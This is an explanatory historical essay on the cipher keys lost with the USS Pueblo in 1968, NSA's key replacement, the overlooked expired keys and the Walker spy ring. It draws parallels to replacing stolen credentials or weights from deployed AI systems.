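# Replacing shared keys after one capture: the USS Pueblo and the theft of credentials or weights from a deployed AI system

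## Machines, keys and shared secrets

On 23 January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship that collected signals intelligence (intercepted radio and radar transmissions), along with its cipher machines and their secret settings. North Korea kept the ship, which by 2013 was the centrepiece of a war museum in Pyongyang and the only commissioned US Navy ship still in foreign possession, according to Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013). Other American ships and stations used the same machines and settings, so the capture raised the question of what the others must change when one party loses a shared secret. Companies that run AI models now face versions of this question when a thief takes the passwords to a model, or the model itself, from one of the places where it runs.

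### What the machine does and what the key does

A cipher machine turns readable text into text that an eavesdropper cannot read, and a matching machine at the other end turns it back. The key is the setting that determines which of an enormous number of possible scramblings the two machines use on a given day. In 1968 a key was usually a printed list or a punched card, which the military calls keying material. Any ship, station or organisation with a copy is a holder of that key.

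In the electronic machines of the 1960s, the key set a starting state from which the circuits produced a long, unpredictable stream of ones and zeros. The machine added this stream to the message digit by digit, without carrying. If part of the message is 1011 and the stream at that point is 0110, the sum sent by radio is 1101. A receiver with the same key produces the same 0110, adds it to 1101 and gets 1011 back, while someone with the same machine but a different key gets nonsense.

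An opponent can try one setting after another. The National Security Agency (NSA), which designed American cipher machines, expected that attack. In *Fifth Lecture*, one of a series he gave to new NSA staff, Boak (1973) explained that designers had to allow for a hundred or more computers working on a single system for years, and to provide more possible settings than those computers could try in that time.

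In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. He applied this to the physical part of the system (tables, code dictionaries, mechanical apparatus), not to the key. He reasoned that if too many people have a system that depends on secrecy, any engagement involving one of them can compromise it for all of them. He thought this was reason enough for the French army to give up the code dictionary it was using. The essay also describes how, during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

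A design can survive the loss of the machine only if its secrecy lies in the key, and it can survive the loss of the key only if the holders can replace it. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is therefore that the correspondents can change the key at will. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends the two requirements to any security system, arguing that secrets should be few and easy to replace because each one is a possible point of failure.

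Kerckhoffs had less faith in replacing keys than that rule suggests. Some of his contemporaries argued that a weak cipher would do, because an army could always change its key. He agreed that the ability to change keys is essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on through a long campaign. His objection was logistical, since commanders scattered across a theatre of war cannot all change keys at a moment's notice, and it still applied in 1968.

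American practice still followed the principle. In a statement drafted soon after the capture, NSA described a thirty-year-old policy of not relying solely on physical protection of the equipment, and added that every machine of the past twenty years had changeable elements. Another declassified record shows that NSA expected forces in the field to lose machines from time to time and relied on the daily change of settings to protect the messages. By February 1969, according to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, eight KW-7s, small teletype cipher machines built for use near the front, had gone missing in Southeast Asia, and the agency presumed that four were compromised. A captor learns a good deal about how American ciphers work from such a machine, but still needs the key to read a message.

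### One transmitter, many silent listeners

Many ships needed the same key because the Navy broadcast messages to the whole fleet. A warship at sea avoids transmitting, because an enemy can locate it by its signal. So a shore station sent every message to all the ships, and each ship's radio room picked out the ones that concerned it. Boak's examples of these messages include weather, ship movements and instructions for the fleet.

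The machine for this job was the KW-37. Hundreds of ships had to be able to listen at once, and any of them had to be able to join at any hour with only the day's key card and without sending anything to the transmitter. The designers solved this problem with clocks. According to jproc.ca's *KWR-37 (JASON)*, the shore station began at midnight Greenwich time and sent without a break for 23 hours and 55 minutes. Before the next start, an operator on each ship unlocked the front of the receiver and replaced the key card. A ship that joined at noon set its receiver's clock, and the receiver ran through the morning's key stream at 570 times normal speed until it caught up with the transmitter. Boak says this took two minutes at most. The KW-37 later gained a second changeable setting, a circuit plate with scrambled wiring that the NSA issued in successive editions. Both card and plate had to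 match the transmitter's.

A captor with the card, the plate and a working receiver becomes one more listener. The shore station cannot detect the captor, because listeners never reply. It can shut out that receiver only by changing the card in the transmitter, and then every legitimate ship needs the new card too.

Separate keys for each ship would avoid this, but would require more key material and more transmissions. Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) calculates the number of books needed for a paper code in which nobody may use the same code group twice. If each of 20 holders has its own code for sending, every holder needs all 20 books, so the network needs 400. A network of 100 holders needs 10,000. With one shared code, each holder needs only one book. On a broadcast, separate keys would also mean enciphering and sending the same weather report once for every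 ship.

The middle course, which Boak calls compartmentation, was to share a key only among units that need to communicate with each other. Each fleet broadcast had its own key. NSA's inventory lists an average of 57 subscribers for the main San Francisco broadcast, with 1,300 copies of its key in distribution. The intelligence broadcast that the Pueblo was receiving from the Philippines had 14 subscribers and 150 copies. Copies probably outnumbered subscribers because ships carried key cards for broadcasts they might need later. The Pueblo still had old cards for eight fleet broadcasts, from Cam Ranh Bay in Vietnam to San Francisco. The risk of loss depends on the number of copies rather than the number of subscribers, because a captor can use any copy.

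### Replacing a key, and what a new key cannot reach

Supersession is the military term for withdrawing a key and putting a new one in force. A key's cryptoperiod is the length of time it stays in force, which was at most 24 hours for the machines aboard the Pueblo. According to Boak, most keys and codes changed daily, a few changed every six hours, and some stayed in force for three days or more, partly depending on how much traffic they carried. Regular changes leave a codebreaker less material to work on and reduce what any single loss reveals. Emergency supersession means replacing a key early because it may have been physically lost.

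Even when keys change daily, a captor can get more than one day's key. Ships at sea cannot collect a new card every day, so the Navy issued keys months ahead. The Pueblo's orders allowed it to carry the current edition and two months in reserve. A captor also gets any old cards that the crew has not yet burned.

The word "may" in Boak's definition matters because, after a capture, nobody at home knows what the crew managed to destroy. The rule is therefore to assume compromise, which means treating everything an adversary could have taken as taken, without waiting for proof. The Pueblo case supports this rule. NSA at first inferred from the ship's signals that the crew had destroyed most, and perhaps all, of the keying material, but American officials began replacing all the keys anyway. A year later, after interviews with the returned crew, the agency concluded that most of the material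 had been compromised. Because the men could not identify which items they had burned, it presumed that North Korea had everything. Replacing a key unnecessarily requires some extra printing and delivery, whereas continuing to trust a compromised key can expose every message sent under it.

How much the new key repairs depends on when the holders sent their messages.

Future messages are easy to protect. The captor has the reserve key cards for the coming months, but they cannot decrypt any messages if the other holders never use those keys. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) rated the threat to future communications from the loss of the machines as zero.

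Current messages are those sent between the loss of a key and the moment its last holder stops using it. How long this exposure lasts depends on the network. On a broadcast, only one station sends, so silencing it ends the exposure but also leaves the ships without their messages. The KW-7 let hundreds of holders send under a common key, so ending the exposure required notifying every one of them.

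Past messages are out of reach. To read them the captor needs the old keys and a recording of the enciphered transmissions, and no order issued afterwards can erase a recording. Whether anyone had made one is usually impossible to know. Boak reported the NSA's general attitude, which was that no deliberate transmission is free from the possibility of hostile interception. In its 1969 report NSA doubted that North Korea could attack the old traffic, but thought the Soviet Union could, provided it had acquired the keys and had recorded the traffic with accurate timing. (Timing matters because a KW-37 receiver finds its place in the stream by the clock.)

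The harm then depends on how long a message stays sensitive. In Boak's example, an artillery spotter stops caring about the secrecy of a target once the shell has landed. Kerckhoffs, by contrast, was thinking of the commander of a besieged town, whose report to the relief army stays sensitive well after the day he sends it.

The NSA's damage assessment sorted the lost keys by month into superseded, current and reserve. The current month's keys could decrypt messages from the preceding weeks as well as current ones.

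### Weights, credentials and deployments

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists largely of its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model can produce a useful continuation of a given text. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and uses them to calculate a response to each request. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without permission.

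Most users never have the weights. They send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and each request carries a credential, such as an API key, a token or a service-account password. An API key is typically a long random string, which the service checks against its records before it answers. Revocation means disabling a credential, and rotation means issuing a new one and disabling the old one. A company's staff and internal programs also use credentials to reach customer data or the storage that holds the weights. Depending on what its owner could do with it, a stolen credential may let a thief run up the owner's bill or reach the weights themselves.

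A deployment is one installation of a model, and who holds the weights and credentials depends on whose machines it runs on. If the developer runs the model, the developer keeps the weights and customers hold only credentials. Often a hosting company runs it instead, either a large cloud provider or a firm that specialises in serving models. The host then holds the weights and issues credentials to customers. It may also store weights that a customer has trained for its own use, as well as credentials for that customer's other systems. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, it holds the weights, and the developer has to rely on the customer's security. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the weights are no longer secret, though the credentials and data used with them may be.

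Extraction means copying credentials or weights out of a deployment without permission. The term also covers copying a model's behaviour by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers, which requires only a working credential. Once the developer learns that a credential has been stolen, it can make the service reject that credential, but replacing stolen weights doesn't stop the thief from running the copy on their own hardware.

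## What the Navy replaced after the Pueblo was captured

To replace the keys lost with the Pueblo in January 1968, American officials had to work out which ones the ship was carrying and who else had them. They started with an advantage because, nineteen days before the capture, the Navy's headquarters in Japan had told the ship which keys to keep and which to leave ashore.

### Ten machines and six current keys

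The Pueblo carried ten cipher machines of four types, according to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, AGER-2*, completed in February 1969 after the agency interviewed the returned crew. Three were KWR-37s, the receiving half of the KW-37 fleet broadcast system. Two were KW-7s, small teletype machines that could send as well as receive. One was a KL-47, an older electromechanical rotor machine used to encipher messages before they were transmitted by other means. The other four were KG-14s, which worked only alongside a KWR-37. A KG-14 used the receiver's key stream to generate another, so that a ship could follow several channels of a broadcast.

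Some of this equipment had no use on the voyage. The ship had no current keys for the KG-14s and needed only two of its KWR-37s. NSA had not approved either type for the mission. Its rules for high-risk areas listed ten machines that a unit could take, including the KW-7 and the KL-47. Anyone who wanted to take another machine had to ask the agency's director, but nobody did. A Navy publication, however, allowed both the KW-37 and the KG-14 on hazardous duty "if deemed necessary".

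An operator arranged the KL-47's rotors each day from a printed list and set up the KW-7's plug boards from a similar list. One page held a month of settings. The KWR-37 instead took punched cards, which came in monthly books of 34. Each day an operator put a card in the reader on the front of the machine and closed the reader. According to NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, a statement apparently drafted soon after the capture, feeler pins made contact through the card's holes, which effectively rewired the machine for the day.

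Inside the receiver, chains of circuits called registers held ones and zeros and shifted them along. Other circuits, called combiners, mixed digits from different points in the registers to produce the key stream. The holes in the card determined which points fed which combiners, so a captor without the card could not know how the parts connected on a given day.

The KWR-37's second secret was the Card Reader Insert Board (CRIB), a sheet of printed wiring glued to a metal plate. It sat inside the card reader and scrambled the connections between the pins and the circuits behind them. Thirteen allied countries also had the KW-37, but NSA limited CRIBs to American holders. NSA concluded that an enemy would need both the card and the CRIB to read the American holders' traffic immediately.

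On 4 January, citing the sensitive nature of the mission, the commander of US naval forces in Japan limited the Pueblo to six machine keys (one for the KWR-37s, two for the KW-7s and three for the KL-47) and some tactical codes, each with two months of reserves. The crew handed in most of the rest at Sasebo before the ship sailed on 10 January. They did not follow the order exactly, keeping April editions of seven items and keys from November and December that they should already have burned. But they did hand in the current cards for the general fleet broadcasts, which did more than anything else to keep the later replacement small.

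### Hammers, axes and a fire on deck

The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. According to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*, the summary volume of the agency's investigation, eleven men worked at one time or another in the cramped research spaces, without enough sledgehammers and fire axes for everyone. They mostly knocked components off the circuit boards and let the pieces fall to the deck. They reached the second KW-7 only after the North Koreans had boarded. They could not find a sledgehammer or an axe, so they pulled out most of its boards and threw them against the bulkhead, but they left in place the two that held the logic for generating the key stream.

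The crew left the spare parts kits for the KWR-37 and the KG-14 untouched under the desk where an operator was maintaining the radio link with Kami Seya, a Navy station in Japan. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could use those kits and the surviving boards to assemble at least one working KW-7, one KWR-37 and one KG-14.

The men tried to destroy the CRIBs. They took them out of the three KWR-37s, put them on the ledge of a hatchway and pounded them with a ball-peen hammer. They then peeled the wiring off the metal plates, pounded both parts again and left the pieces in the room.

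In February 1969, NSA tested how well the crew's methods of destruction worked. Its staff broke up three CRIBs as the crew had described and put all three back together in about 30 minutes. The KL-47's rotors were destroyed more thoroughly in the same test, and the agency concluded that the crew had probably destroyed theirs. When the staff hammered circuit boards, the components came off easily but the boards hardly broke. The wiring printed on a bare board is enough to reveal how the cipher works, so the crew had spent much of their time removing the parts that mattered less.

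The paper keys should have been easier to destroy. Most of them were in a safe outside the officers' wardroom, but the ship's emergency plan assigned nobody to empty it. The custodian was elsewhere when the order to destroy came, and took about ten minutes to start for the safe. Men began burning papers inside the ship, but smoke drove them onto the open deck, where they burned material for roughly ten more minutes until North Korean fire wounded several of them, one fatally. The burning largely stopped then, about half an hour before the North Koreans boarded. Two bags of material that the custodian had taken from the safe were left on the deck instead of being thrown overboard.

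Most of the men at the safe did not normally work with cipher material, so they could not say afterwards which items they had burned. NSA could account for the burning of two of the 36 books of key cards, and probably part of a third. The custodian said he had burned every key list, but other men described burning white envelopes that were probably key lists well after he said he had finished. The only documents NSA could firmly identify as destroyed were three January editions of tactical codes, which someone in the radio room had lashed to a tool box and thrown into the sea.

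NSA believed early on that the crew had destroyed most of the keys, partly because of messages from the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *USS Pueblo AGER 2 Background Information* says that before the link with Kami Seya went dead, the crew reported that they were destroying all the key lists and that North Korea would get some publications.

### From the first message to 1 March

NSA received the first urgent message about the Pueblo at 23:45 local time on 22 January. That was 04:45 GMT on 23 January, the time the U.S. Department of Defense gives for the boarding. According to NSA, officials began replacing the ship's keys as soon as the news reached Washington.

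On 24 January, officials told every other holder of the six machine keys to stop using them immediately. NSA recorded only the date, so the order went out somewhere between 19 and 48 hours after the capture, depending on the time of day and the time zone of the recorded date. During that interval, North Korea may have held a valid key card for the intelligence broadcast, and NSA counted the broadcast's messages of 24 January among those exposed.

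Stopping use of the keys required only a message, so it was quicker than replacing them, but it left holders without a key. Normally they could have opened the next month's edition early, but the Pueblo had carried reserve editions too, so those were also unsafe. The replacements had to be, in NSA's words, "material not aboard the PUEBLO". The agency did not specify whether it printed new keys or brought forward editions for months beyond those the ship held.

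Officials gave a weaker order for the tactical codes and authentication systems, telling holders to use them as little as possible until replacements arrived. These systems were mostly printed aids for short-lived purposes, such as disguising a number, encrypting a ship's call sign or checking that a radio caller was friendly. A complete stop would have been hard partly because there were so many copies. NSA's inventory lists 26,259 copies per edition across the five such items current in January, about eight times as many as for the six machine keys. Australian, British and Canadian forces held some of those copies.

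| Current key or code aboard | System | Copies per edition | Order of 24 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence broadcast from the Philippines | KW-37 | 150 | Stop use |
| Navy worldwide ship-to-shore, emergency back-up | KW-7 | 1,800 | Stop use |
| Navy Pacific, communications intelligence | KW-7 | 50 | Stop use |
| Navy Pacific, hazardous duty | KL-47 | 800 | Stop use |
| Joint worldwide, communications intelligence | KL-47 | 317 | Stop use |
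| Navy worldwide, officers' eyes only | KL-47 | 105 | Stop use |
| Five tactical codes and authentication systems | Mostly printed aids | 26,259 in total | Minimise use |

Officials finished replacing the reserve keys by 1 March, 37 days after the order, according to a July 1969 report by Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director. He gave that date for all the reserve material, but the fuller assessment from February suggests that it applies mainly to the tactical codes. NSA replaced the editions of those codes due to take effect in March, while holders kept using the February editions sparingly, although North Korea presumably had them. NSA stated that replacing the machine keys left no future traffic exposed, which can be true only if holders had new keys by the start of February or sent nothing under the old ones. It therefore took 37 days to replace the last and least sensitive items, and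 the machine networks may have had new keys much sooner.

NSA gave two reasons for the slower handling of the tactical codes. The messages lost their value quickly, and if an enemy had been reading them in Vietnam, American forces would have noticed that he knew about their missions in advance, which they had not. This evidence is weaker than what the agency has for the machine keys, since an enemy can read a code without visibly acting on it. It was probably good enough for codes whose contents mattered for a few hours.

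### Whether the entire fleet changed keys

Judging by NSA's own figures, the Navy replaced far fewer keys after the capture than a fleet-wide change would have required. Some accounts of the KW-37 say the Navy issued new keys to ships throughout the world, which could easily give the impression that the entire fleet had to change its keys.

The six current machine keys aboard the Pueblo had 3,222 copies per edition. For the broadcast receivers, the number was only 150, all for the intelligence broadcast. The general fleet broadcasts, which most ships relied on for orders and weather reports, used other cards. NSA listed eight of these broadcasts, with 12,000 copies of their cards per edition. The Pueblo had handed in the current and future editions of all eight at Sasebo, so no ship that relied on these broadcasts had to change anything because of the January keys.

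The off-loading covered much more than those eight broadcasts. NSA's inventory of the November keys still aboard includes 28 machine keys whose later editions the crew had turned in. One edition of all 28 came to about 35,750 copies. Had the ship sailed with its normal stock, officials would have had to withdraw nearly 39,000 copies of the current edition. Because of the order of 4 January, they had to withdraw 3,222, about a twelfth as many.

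The amount of traffic follows a similar pattern. The eight general broadcasts carried about 65,000 messages in November 1967, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 on the intelligence broadcast. The three KL-47 lists together carried fewer than 800. There is no count for the two KW-7 lists, but the Navy described traffic on one as high and on the other as low.

Officials had to replace more than 3,222 keys because the Pueblo also carried reserves. It held three future editions of two of the keys, two future editions of the intelligence broadcast's cards, and one of each of the others. If the number of copies stayed the same from month to month, those editions came to about 8,600 copies. Including the current edition, nearly 11,800 machine keys lost their value because one ship had a single set (or, for the broadcast cards, two sets).

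The claim about ships throughout the world has some support. Three of the six keys were distributed worldwide, and the emergency KW-7 list went out in 1,800 naval copies. Several other worldwide Navy lists had the same number, which suggests that 1,800 was the usual quantity for a key meant to reach most of the Navy. A radio room in the Atlantic could well have received a new list because of a capture off Korea. But the emergency list was a back-up that carried little traffic, and replacing it would not have interrupted the ship's ordinary communications. The Army, the Air Force, the CIA and NSA also had copies of one of the KL-47 lists.

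The official statements from the time mostly describe the narrower operation, though one is worded loosely enough to mislead. In its early statement, NSA wrote that officials were superseding "all keying elements" the ship carried. A page later it referred to superseding "all of the keying materials", which, read alone, could mean every key in the fleet. Tordella was more precise a year later in a memorandum to the Pentagon's research directorate. According to the summary in NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, he reported that certain items had been replaced as a precaution and that the use of others had been suspended or reduced.

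The CRIBs complicate this conclusion because it is unclear whether NSA replaced them. NSA counted the CRIB as part of the January keying material and told all holders of the KW-37 material that had been aboard to stop using it. The agency also stated that it had replaced all future keying material except the tactical and miscellaneous items. Read literally, this could include the CRIB. But the inventory of reserve material lists only key cards for the KW-37, with no later edition of the CRIB, and the agency did not state anywhere that it had issued a new one.

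The declassified assessments do not settle whether NSA replaced the CRIB or left it in service, which affects the size of the whole operation. The Pueblo had November cards for nine KW-37 broadcasts, yet the inventory has only one type of CRIB, and the list of items handed in at Sasebo has none. That suggests that one type served many broadcasts, perhaps all the purely American ones. If so, replacing it would have meant sending a new CRIB to every American ship that used it, which would be much closer to a fleet-wide change. If NSA left it in service, the new key cards would still have kept North Korea out, because reading a broadcast takes both. But anyone who had the reconstructed CRIB and later stole a card could have read the broadcasts at once.

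### Why NSA kept the machines

Nobody replaced the machines. In February 1969 the Pentagon's research directorate asked Howard Barlow, who ran communications security at NSA, whether the agency would speed up its development work because of the loss. According to NSA, Barlow replied that the agency's policy was to rely on daily keys, so it neither needed nor wanted an emergency change of hardware, though it greatly regretted losing the technology. The next month the agency's director, Marshall Carter, made the same argument to a House subcommittee and showed its members photographs of the machines and samples of the keys.

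NSA had already acted on this policy with the KW-7. It had kept the machine in service after the losses in Southeast Asia. It had also given the design to Australia and New Zealand, and had given it or was giving it to every NATO country. The Pueblo's capture was worse than the earlier losses because North Korea also got the manuals and could interrogate the men who repaired the machines. An enemy could therefore learn the design faster and more completely, but NSA had assumed from the start that one would eventually learn it.

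The case for keeping the KL-47 was even stronger. NATO countries had about 10,000 KL-7s, which worked the same way, and NSA thought the Soviet Union had very probably learned the design years before. Soviet agents had recently tried to obtain key lists and rotors but had shown no interest in the machine, which NSA took as a sign that they no longer needed one.

The same reasoning fits the other two machines less well. NSA had no report of an earlier compromise of the KW-37, though it thought one more likely than for the KG-14 because more countries had the KW-37. The KG-14 was newer, and only Britain, Canada and Australia had received it. Working out its design from intercepted signals alone would have taken Soviet codebreakers years of expensive work, which a captured machine let them skip. Losing these two designs therefore mattered, and the machines could stay in service only because their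 security did not depend on keeping the designs secret.

NSA stated this with varying confidence. Its February assessment called the threat to American communications from the lost equipment minimal. Its summary volume called the threat zero to minimal, but added that knowledge of the design might help with future attacks if computers ever became powerful enough. Tordella's July report rated the threat to future communications as zero and left out the point about computers, though it still described the overall threat as minimal. The caveat about computers was reasonable, since nobody could be sure how powerful they would become while the machines remained in service.

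Keeping the machines also had a more immediate drawback, because stolen keys were now easier to use. Before the capture, a thief with a KG-14 key card would also have needed to obtain the machine or work out its design. Afterwards, anyone with North Korea's information could use the card straight away, provided they had recorded the transmissions. NSA recognised this and expected more determined attempts to steal or buy keys. The Walker spy ring went on to supply keys to the Soviet Union for years. Replacing every machine would have made stolen keys harder to use again, but only until an enemy captured one of the new machines.

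### The EP-3 in 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the EP-3E landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had thrown about 95% of the keys and codebooks out of the aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, released with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001* (2017). They tore the remaining 16 by hand, which was no more effective than it had been on the Pueblo, since American experts reconstructed key tape from similar pieces. They also erased the keys stored in the 16 cipher machines left on board. NSA ordered replacements the same day and sent the new keys by radio where it could. Within 15 hours of the landing, holders had new versions of every key at risk except one. As in 1968, the same types of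 machine stayed in service. The messages still at risk were those sent on 31 March and 1 April, if China had recorded them and could piece the keys together.

The exception was the worldwide key for the Global Positioning System (GPS), which receivers use to check that a signal is genuine. The key had 250,000 users, including some in allied countries, and nobody had ever replaced it everywhere at once. Replacing it took until 12 April. In those 11 days China could in principle have fed false positions to American forces, though nobody noticed any sign that it did. The U.S. Navy and NSA credited earlier experience in Europe, which had taught the command responsible for GPS to place the next editions of the key near its users in advance. Such stocks help only if the captured unit isn't carrying them too. The EP-3 had nearly a month of future keys and codebook pages on board, and the Pueblo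 had carried its reserves for February and March.

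## What new keys did not repair

The new keys issued after the Pueblo's capture did not protect two sets of messages. The first was from November and December 1967. The ship still had the keys for those months, which officials in Washington thought the crew had burned. The second was sent over the next seventeen years, while John Walker, a Navy radioman, and his accomplices were selling the new keys to the Soviet Union.

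### Keys the crew should have burned

Navy rules required a ship's custodian to destroy an expired key by the 15th of the following month. The Pueblo's custodian should therefore have destroyed the November keys by 15 December and the December keys by 15 January, eight days before the capture. The Pueblo still had 34 machine keys from November and six from December.

According to NSA, most of the instructions aboard allowed a custodian to destroy the keys by the 15th "or as soon as possible thereafter". The Navy also authorised destroying them on the 15th itself, which seemed to forbid doing it any sooner. A custodian who waited until then would still have had the December keys when the ship left Sasebo a few days earlier. But the order of 4 January made no allowance for expired keys, so the ship should have sailed without either month's keys.

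The Navy's central records office in Washington had sent the ship a list authorising it to destroy the old keys, but the Post Office returned the list undelivered. Standing instructions still required the custodian to burn the keys if no list arrived, and to report that he had done so. In January 1968 officials reasoned that an experienced custodian with those instructions must have followed them. The returned list was a reason to check, and they could have looked for his report, but NSA's account does not mention anyone doing so.

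Officials stopped assuming compromise when it came to the expired keys, where they most needed that rule. They replaced the current keys even though the ship's own signals gave evidence that the crew was burning them. For the expired keys they had only a regulation, and they assumed it had been followed. Expired keys are easy to overlook because nobody expects to use them again, and old credentials can survive in the stored records of AI agents for the same reason.

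### What the old keys could decrypt

NSA had message counts for three of the four types of machine, and put the total for the two months at about 117,000.

| System | November keys aboard | December keys aboard | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KW-37, general fleet broadcasts | 8 | 0 | About 65,000 |
| KW-37, intelligence broadcast | 1 | 1 | 26,000 to 28,000 |
| KG-14, extra broadcast channels | 8 | 0 | About 21,000 |
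| KL-47 | 12 | 3 | About 4,100 |
| KW-7 | 5 | 2 | No count; volume mostly "high" |

The general broadcasts carried orders, supply requests and administrative messages classified up to Secret. The intelligence broadcast carried Top Secret reports based on intercepted communications.

To read a fleet broadcast from November, an adversary needed that day's key card, a working receiver or a full understanding of one, and an accurately timed recording of the transmission. For a KG-14 channel, it also needed a recording of the KW-37 broadcast that drove the channel. Some broadcasts also required the CRIB, and NSA recorded that the intelligence broadcast was one of them. But five of the eight general broadcasts had "Allied" in their titles, and the allies had no CRIBs, so for those five the card was probably enough without a CRIB.

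Only the Soviet Union was collecting American traffic on the necessary scale, so the exposure depended on whether North Korea gave the Soviets the cards. NSA could not establish whether it did.

Soon after the capture, NSA had been far more confident. It said American communications security could not suffer even if North Korea had taken every machine and key list intact, because replacement had begun at once. At worst, it said, the captors might read the few messages sent to and from the Pueblo.

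This was wrong even for the January keys. The KL-47 and KW-7 lists aboard exposed whatever any ship or station had sent under them since 1 January. Tordella made a similar mistake in his July 1969 report when he called the loss of the January keys largely academic because the captors apparently already had the decrypted messages. That was true of the intelligence broadcast from 5 to 23 January. The ship had received as many as 8,000 of those messages, according to *Spy Ship Pueblo* (Prados and Cheevers, 2014), and copies were still on board. But almost nothing sent under the other five machine keys had gone to the Pueblo, so losing those keys exposed messages the captors had not already found on the ship.

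### The review that nobody ordered

After losing a key, a government can review its own messages to work out what an enemy could have learned from them. The messages stay exposed, but commanders find out which plans, positions and sources they should no longer treat as secret. Because Washington presumed that the crew had burned the expired keys, nobody ordered such a review of the November and December messages.

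The error came to light only in December 1968, eleven months after the capture, when the crew returned and answered questions in San Diego. By then much of the record of the broadcasts no longer existed, and NSA acknowledged that it therefore could not assess the damage. The agency knew roughly how many messages were at risk but could no longer find out what most of them contained.

In February 1969 NSA blamed much of the harm on the crew's surplus paper. It judged that the damage to American ciphers would have been negligible if the ship had carried only what it was authorised to carry and the crew had practised destroying it. That may be too optimistic, given how badly the destruction went, but the old keys certainly gave untrained men more to burn in the few minutes they had.

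### John Walker's keys

In October 1967 Walker, a watch officer at the Atlantic Fleet's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell secrets. He had brought a list of the next month's settings for the KL-47. Boris Solomatin, who ran the embassy's KGB station, judged the list genuine by comparing its markings with those on NSA papers from another spy, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). Some accounts say Walker started later; the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* (2026) gives December. But Solomatin, Walker and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed Walker, all agreed on October.

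In early January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured two KW-7s with their manuals.

Walker retired from the Navy in 1976. By then he had recruited another radioman, Jerry Whitworth, who went on copying secrets until he left the service in the autumn of 1983. Whitworth supplied photographs of five cipher systems and some of their key lists. The Pueblo had carried four of the five types.

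Key lists suited a spy because they were small. Walker estimated that photographing only 20 of the messages he saw on each watch would have used more than 100 rolls of film in six months, and at first everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside a soda can. A KL-47 key list had a month of settings on one page. In November 1967, one page for the Navy's general network in the Pacific covered 1,822 messages.

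### How copied keys undid the replacement

In the months after the capture, the holders of a KW-7 network's old key list stopped using it, and NSA sent out a new one. For the moment, nobody could read the network's new messages with a captured machine alone.

The new list travelled through the Navy's normal distribution system to every radio room on the network. If Walker worked in one of them, he could photograph the list and put it back in the safe. He left the film at a hiding place for the KGB to collect. If Soviet stations had recorded the network's transmissions and the KGB had the machine's design, the KGB could decrypt everything sent under that list. The next month's list came by the same route. An emergency replacement would have arrived ahead of schedule, but the same people would have handled it.

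Some machines, such as the KL-47, also depended on the secret wiring inside their rotors. The key list showed the operator how to arrange the rotors, but it was useless to anyone who didn't know the wiring, and the Pueblo's crew had probably destroyed their rotors. The KGB gave Walker an electronic device that could read the wiring.

The Navy's supply arrangements gave Walker access to more keys. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Decade of the Spy*, supply ships carried several months of key lists because of how the Navy deploys. Walker served aboard one of these ships, the Niagara Falls, and Whitworth later held the same post. Keeping future keys near their users speeds up an emergency replacement, as it did for the GPS key in 2001, but it also lets anyone with access to the stock copy more keys.

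Tordella came close to describing the danger in July 1969. In an NSA report he signed, he warned that detailed knowledge of American practice would "greatly facilitate exploitation of key acquired from clandestine procurement". He added that the buyer would have to identify the circuit the key belonged to and would need accurately timed recordings of that circuit.

The Pueblo's general manuals described several thousand editions of keying material, including each one's purpose, holders and dates of use, and showed where the Navy kept reserves. NSA saw that a foreign service could use the manuals to decide which keys to steal and to match a stolen key with the right intercepts. It did not know that Walker had already been selling keys for well over a year. Prados and Cheevers point out that the agency called the threat from the lost machines minimal, reasoning that an enemy lacked the keys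 to use them.

Replacing the machines would not have solved this. After the capture, NSA issued a modified KW-7 and new technical manuals. Walker sold the Soviet Union a copy of the manual, according to Station HYPO, a website about the history of naval codebreaking. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, argues that with Walker and Whitworth inside the Navy's communications, any new system would have reached Moscow immediately.

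The belief that the keys were safe also made it easier to put off buying better equipment. The Pentagon later asked the armed services to share the cost of updating their cipher machines, and they refused because they had other expenses. A retired senior Navy communications officer told the U.S. Naval Institute that the Navy knew the KW-7 was vulnerable, but that NSA never told it of any problem with the key lists except that some had been lost in crashes.

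### A theft that left nothing missing

Emergency replacement starts when somebody notices a loss. The Pueblo's capture was obvious, but when Walker photographed a key list, the original stayed in the safe and every count of copies came out right. In a 2001 thesis on the fleet broadcast system, Major Laura Heath concluded that its auditing methods could not detect illicit copying even in theory, and that far too many people had access to the keys (abstract in Schneier, 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Checks on those people were also weak. Walker forged the renewal of his own security clearance with a rubber stamp he bought at a local shop.

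Soviet intelligence ships began turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests, which hinted at a leak. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, one of the Navy's most experienced analysts of the Soviet fleet, noticed that the Soviets knew things they should not have. He sometimes wondered whether communications were compromised but had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable movements, and those explanations were often plausible.

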